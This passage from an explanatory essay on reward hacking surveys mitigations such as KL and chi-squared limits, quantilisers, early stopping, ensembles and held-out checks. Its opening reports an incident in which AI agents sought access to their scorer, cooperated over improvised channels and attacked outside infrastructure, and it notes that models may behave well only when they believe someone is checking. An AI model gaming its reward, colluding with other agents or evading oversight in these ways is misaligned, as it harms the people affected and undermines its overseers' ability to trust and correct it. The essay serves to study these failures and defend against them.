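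The agents' motives are hard to reduce to a desire for a high score. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in the scorer or access to it. METR didn't check those classifications carefully. But it also describes agents that risked their own success to run experiments that could only help the others, which is odd behaviour for an agent that cares only about its own score.

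OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that they generalised this to improvised channels, which resembles goal misgeneralisation. It also says that training then reinforced the improvised cooperation. A learned tendency and a faulty reward could have strengthened each other, so the failure may not have a single cause.

The setting mattered too. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their channel. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could cut attacks on outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

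That last result resembles the step of restoring the environment, and it shows that the setting strongly affected whether the agents attacked. It doesn't rule out the training rewards as a cause, because a policy can learn a bad habit in training and show it only under some instructions. Højmark and colleagues' results also suggest that a model that follows its beliefs about the grader might behave well under the commercial instructions only because they imply that someone is checking.

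To separate these causes, OpenAI could train a second model from the same starting point with the faulty tasks repaired. It could then give both models the same mixture of solvable and impossible tasks, with and without the commercial instructions. If the second model attacked much less often, the faulty rewards would be an important cause. OpenAI's published analysis of the models' behaviour doesn't include this comparison, and outsiders can't make it. METR couldn't even query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

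METR has since called for independent investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to find out what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced them. They would need the training rewards and saved copies of the model, as well as transcripts of the incident.

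## Limit the optimisation or correct the proxy

If the reward favoured the bad replies, the company can limit how hard it optimises that reward, or correct it. Limiting optimisation leaves the faulty proxy in place but keeps the agent close to a policy that already behaves acceptably. The company gives up any improvement it could have gained by optimising further. Correcting the reward requires someone who can tell a good reply from a bad one. This takes expert time, and more of it whenever optimisation turns up a new kind of reply.

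In the invented help-desk example, limiting the optimisation is enough for billing questions, where choosing from a few drafts improves the service. For technical faults, choosing between even two drafts makes the service worse, so only correcting the proxy helps.

Both responses need some measurement of true reward. Without one, the company can't tell how strict a limit to set or whether a correction has worked.

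### The KL penalty

The usual limit in training on human preferences is a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy. Write P(y) for the proxy score of a reply y, and π₀(y) for its probability under the reference policy. Training maximises the average proxy score minus the KL divergence times a weight λ. The best policy reweights the replies as in Gans's example:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(P(y)/λ) / Z,

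where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For any policy π, the penalised score works out as λ log Z minus λ times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π is π*.

Here is the result for the support agent's four plans on billing questions. A single unoptimised draft has a true value of 4.09.

| Penalty weight λ | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy value | Average true value |
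|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.83 | 6.71 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 7.74 | 7.29 |
| 0.5 | 2.19 | 8.41 | 5.41 |
| 0.25 | 6.34 | 9.87 | −3.25 |

True value is highest with λ near 1, when about 3% of replies are discouraging. When λ is 0.25, 94% are. The company would see only the first three columns, which don't show where the service starts to get worse. The penalty controls how far the policy moves, but the right distance depends on errors the company hasn't measured. If those errors have heavy tails, even a strict penalty may not help, because a policy can raise its proxy score enormously while barely moving.

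### Limiting where the policy goes

The usual penalty compares the choices that two policies make in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising changes in visit frequencies instead, which also reflect the situations a policy brings about. In their blood-glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can stay close to the reference policy by the usual measure while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The two measures coincide for a chatbot that answers one message at a time, but they can differ greatly for an agent that works through many steps.

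They also replace KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence* (χ²). For everything the optimised policy does, this measure takes the number of times more often it does that thing than the reference policy, averages those ratios over all occurrences and subtracts one. If a reply becomes 100 times as common, each occurrence adds 100 to the total before averaging. With KL divergence, each would add only log 100, or about 4.6, so chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily.

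The change comes with a guarantee. Let r again be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. Measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

The square-root term allows for the proxy's errors. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen, even though nobody has measured it on the new policy.

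*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* starts from the same definition but trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. With the proxy gain written as g, this leads to

true gain ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

This is the exact worst case, so no better guarantee is possible from r alone. The table shows the results of both formulas for the four policies above, with gains converted back to the original points.

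| Penalty weight λ | χ² | Actual true gain | Guaranteed gain, original formula | Guaranteed gain, exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.62 | 2.26 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.20 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 0.25 | 878 | −7.34 | −7.38 | −7.34 |

A company that chose the setting with the highest guaranteed gain would choose λ = 1, the best of the four. But it would need to know that r is 0.99 and not 1. Discouraging replies are so rare that a reviewer who reads 500 random drafts will probably see none, and would then estimate a perfect correlation. With r at 1, the allowance for errors vanishes and neither formula would limit the optimisation.

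Both limits did well in experiments that Laidlaw and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better), in units that differ between environments.

| Environment | Reference policy | No limit | KL limit on choices | Chi-squared limit on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
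| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Either limit prevented the collapse. The chi-squared limit on visits clearly did better for blood glucose, but the difference for chat was smaller than the variation between runs. These figures overstate how well every method would work in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty weight for each one, which a company can't do.

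*Robust Optimization* avoids this by choosing r according to the worst-case return, which gave values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose. Its policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, as expected given that they were trained for it, but were only competitive on the true reward. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a principled way to choose r.

### Early stopping

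Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping training at a calculated point. Their rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step, divide the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy moves in the space of visit frequencies. Stop before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction).

The proxy gain per unit of distance depends on the angle between the step and the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction may differ from the proxy's by up to θ. If the two angles add up to more than 90 degrees, the step could lower the true reward, so the rule stops optimisation.

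For the cleaning robot whose proxy deducts half a point for the kitchen, for example, the angle between the proxy and the owner's true reward is about 41 degrees, so the threshold is about 1.34. The proxy gain per unit of distance drops from about 2.1 to 0.5 where the robot's path turns, so the rule stops the optimisation there, where the true reward is highest. But if the designer had assumed the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.36, and the robot would have kept optimising until it stopped cleaning the kitchen altogether.

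A bound that is too generous also sacrifices reward. Suppose the proxy had been exactly right, and cleaning the kitchen really did lose half a point. A designer who still allowed for 41 degrees would stop at the same place and give up 0.19 points.

In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, though less when the angle was small. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. The rule also relies on visit frequencies, which are hard to estimate in large environments, so it isn't ready for language models. More practically, they suggest collecting more information about the true reward at the stopping point.

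### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser* limits how strongly actions are selected for their proxy score. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by that score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To illustrate the problem, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

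No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If each action a has some hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution.

Suppose q is 0.01 and the trusted distribution is the support agent's ordinary drafts on billing questions. The top 1% of drafts includes all the discouraging replies (0.1% of drafts), and the other 0.9% are careful fixes. The quantiliser therefore sends a careful fix 90% of the time and a discouraging reply 10% of the time, with an average proxy value of 8.2.

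The proxy overrates each discouraging reply by 14 points. For ordinary drafts, the average overestimate is 0.001 × 14 = 0.014 points. With q at 0.01, the quantiliser's average overestimate can be at most 100 times that, or 1.4 points. Its average proxy score is 8.2, so its average true value must be at least 8.2 − 1.4 = 6.8, which is also the actual value here. Raising q to 0.2 would increase the true value to 7.94, while lowering it to 0.001 would make the agent send only discouraging replies.

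The company could approximate this by drawing 10,000 drafts and sending one at random from the best 100. Best-of-10,000 would almost always send a discouraging reply. Drawing more drafts while still choosing from the best 1% makes the quantiliser's ranking more precise without increasing the optimisation pressure. The company would have to apply the method to whole plans, because an agent that used q = 0.01 at each of three steps could make a bad sequence a million times as likely.

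The guarantee is useful only if the trusted distribution rarely contains the hidden harm. *When to use quantilization* argues that teachers may forget to penalise some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That is plausible for transcripts of good human agents, but less plausible for an agent's own drafts on technical faults, because a fifth of those drafts are discouraging.

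Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers proxies that can also underrate actions. Hidden benefits can then cancel hidden harm in the average, so a low average no longer shows that the harm is small. If each action's hidden benefit can be as large as b, the guarantee falls by a further b(1 − q)/q, which is 99b when q is 0.01. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, there is no guarantee.

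Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, and they beat agents trained to maximise the proxy on all three. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better on Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the trained systems only approximated the quantiliser, but it shows that the guarantee may not hold for a trained approximation.

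### How much optimisation the data can support

The amount of preference data also limits what optimisation can achieve. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues published a law that combines the two:

true gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL divergence the company allows, M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy, σ is the standard deviation of true reward across replies, and p is the fraction of all possible replies that are candidate answers to a given prompt.

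The two terms come from separate arguments. If true rewards are normally distributed, moving a policy by K nats can raise their average by at most σ√(2K). The comparisons set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The proxy has no information about any other reply, so it can at most identify the best of those 2pM.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the limits meet at log(600,001), or about 13.3 nats, where the ceiling is 5.16 standard deviations. Allowing more divergence can't raise that ceiling, and doubling the number of comparisons raises it only to 5.29. Best-of-n reaches 13.3 nats at about 1.6 million drafts.

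Setting p to 1 is generous because it treats every reply as a possible answer to every message. If only one reply in a thousand is relevant, the limits meet at 6.4 nats, or about 1,600 drafts. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylised quantity and don't measure it. A company can therefore use the law to see that data and optimisation should grow together, but not to choose the number of drafts.

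To test the law, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The two curves were too close to separate for that proxy, but √log M fitted better for the larger ones. The pattern also held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

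This is good evidence that additional comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence about where the limits meet, because 8,192 drafts amount to only about 8.0 nats, well short of 13.3. With p = 1, the formula's data limit would exceed 8.0 nats at about 1,500 comparisons, yet the measured peak kept rising far past 1,500. So either the real proxies were below the theoretical ceiling or p was much smaller than 1.

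The model assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed, so knowing that one reply is good doesn't help predict whether a similar one is. The experiment used a gold model instead of people, and it reweighted replies from a fixed policy instead of training a new one. The formula is also only a ceiling, so it doesn't predict that true reward will fall once optimisation passes the meeting point. Most importantly for the company, it assumes that someone chose the comparisons in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards. That assumption doesn't hold for a company that labels the replies its optimised agent produces.

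### Fresh labels on optimised replies

To correct a reward model, the company can run the optimiser at the strength it plans to use, have experts judge the highest-scoring replies, and retrain the reward model with those judgements added. It then has to optimise again and have the new top replies judged, because the retrained model gives its highest scores to different replies.

Which replies an expert labels matters more than how many. An expert would have to read about 13,000 random billing drafts to find as many discouraging replies as there are among 20 winners, each chosen from a thousand drafts. Labelling the winners corrects the proxy where its errors do the most harm, even if such replies are a tiny part of what the agent normally writes.

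Fresh labels can't correct an error that the experts share. If the experts also like an authoritative tone, they will approve the highest-scoring replies and confirm the mistake. For the help desk, phoning customers a month later would provide better labels than a second opinion on the text. But these labels come late, and the company must send the replies to get them, so it should start with a few customers and low-stakes cases.

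### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A cheaper correction uses several reward models, trained from different starting points or on different samples of the data. When their scores for a reply differ, the company lowers that reply's average score. Suppose three models give the discouraging reply 10, 4 and 13, and all give a careful fix 8. The discouraging reply has the higher average, 9, but subtracting one standard deviation lowers it to 4.4, below the careful fix's 8. If all three models had given the discouraging reply 10, it would have received no penalty and would have won.

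Reward models trained on the same annotators' judgements are likely to share the annotators' mistakes. In the chat experiments of *Robust Optimization*, an ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward, and its worst-case result was lower than the max-min method's. The ensemble comes from *Helping or herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023), which reports that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

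Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports a much larger effect. The method reduces a reward when several estimates of an action's value disagree, or when annotators do. In the best case, it cut reward-hacking incidents by 93.6%, but that result came from small grid environments, and the annotators were synthetic. Singha also assumes that the uncertainty of the models and annotators limits the size of the proxy's error. That assumption fails when they confidently share an error, which the help desk has reason to worry about.

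Uncertainty penalties also lower the scores of good but unusual replies. The cautious robot in inverse reward design has the same drawback. The company can reduce this problem by sending uncertain replies to an expert instead of rejecting them, which also produces useful labels.

### Why one patch may not be enough

If a company adds a penalty for the discouraging replies it finds, the tendency behind them may remain, as Arbital warns. A system that selects by score will then pick whichever reply now scores highest, and the proxy may overrate that reply too.

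Suppose one draft in 2,000 falsely promises a call from an engineer. The proxy scores this reply 9, but its true value is −2. Nobody had noticed it because, with many drafts, the discouraging reply was nearly always chosen instead. The company then corrects the discouraging reply's score to −4. With 16 drafts per billing question, the false promise is chosen less than 1% of the time, and the patch appears to have fixed the problem completely. With 5,000 drafts, it is chosen 92% of the time, and the average true value is about −1.2. That is better than the −3.9 before the patch, but still worse than not replying to any customers.

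Patching may work because the company needs to correct only the bad replies that score above the best good reply, which scores 8 here. If there are few of these, a few rounds of patching may be enough. But a more capable agent, or one with new tools, may find other bad replies that score above 8.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a patch in a setting where every exploit had been listed. A robot on a grid of 25 cells had to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin. Its reward came from a sensor that counted the cells without visible dirt, so covering dirt with a rug raised the reward as much as removing it. An agent trained only on this reward covered two pieces and delivered none.

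Osei then penalised both ways of raising the sensor's score without delivering dirt: covering the dirt and still holding it when time ran out. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two pieces. Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the gaming, but the accounts in the same paper show that the agent picked up another piece and never delivered it. The agent may have held that piece to exploit the sensor, or it may just have taken a slow route to the bin.

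We can't attribute all of the improvement to the penalty, because the second agent also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei also knew every way the proxy could exceed the true reward in that small world, and the penalties add up to exactly the difference between the two. No one could list every way a proxy might exceed the true reward for a help desk.

### Held-out checks

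To find out whether a limit or correction worked, the company needs a measure that wasn't used in training, such as phone calls to customers whose tickets stayed closed. The measure should also rely on different evidence from the reward, unlike OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which relied on the same kind of evidence.

A check is no longer independent once the company uses it to choose which version to release. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of its agent, each of which really solves 80% of problems. It phones 100 customers per version and releases the one with the best result. Chance alone will make the results vary by about four percentage points, and the best of the 20 results will average about 87%, so the company will report an improvement that doesn't exist.

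Sampling error is the milder problem, because phoning more customers reduces it. Some customers may also say their problem is solved just to end the call. If one version's manner encourages this, choosing by the phone results favours that version, however many people the company calls. The phone check is then a proxy too, and using it to choose among 20 versions is best-of-20 selection on that proxy. Repeatedly redesigning the agent until it passes the check optimises against the proxy even more strongly.

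In their chat experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for true reward to evaluate the results. They didn't train a policy on it for comparison, because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. A measure can be good enough to evaluate a policy trained on something else and still fail as a training target.

The company should therefore keep two sets of checks, one for choosing between versions and settings and the other for a single final test of the chosen version. If that version fails and the company changes it in response, the next final test needs new customers and, ideally, a different measure of success.

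### What to do, and in what order

For the help desk, a reasonable order of work would be:

1. **Look for errors at the top.** Before releasing anything, run the agent on real tickets at the planned strength and somewhat beyond it. Have experts judge the highest-scoring replies alongside some random ones. Set aside the customers and tickets for the final check.
2. **Decide whether a limit can work.** If the random replies are acceptable and mild optimisation improves them, the company can start with a limit. If mild optimisation already makes them worse, it should correct the proxy first.
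3. **Correct the cause.** Label the winning replies, look for what the bad ones have in common, and retrain the reward model. Then optimise again at full strength.
4. **Increase optimisation in steps.** Stop when the experts' average score stops rising, or earlier if a rare reply could do serious harm, because an average can hide it.
5. **Run the final check once.** If the agent fails, go back to the last setting that worked.
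6. **Measure again after any change.** New customers, new tools, more drafts, longer training and a retrained reward model all count, as does a patch. Some changes happen outside the company, so it should also phone a few customers every month.

If the experts can't judge the replies reliably, the company can't correct the proxy or tell when to stop optimising. It should instead keep the agent close to a policy it already trusts and restrict what the agent can do. The catastrophe theorem of Marklund and colleagues supports the same caution for very capable systems. At the help desk, the agent could draft replies about technical faults while a person decides which to send.
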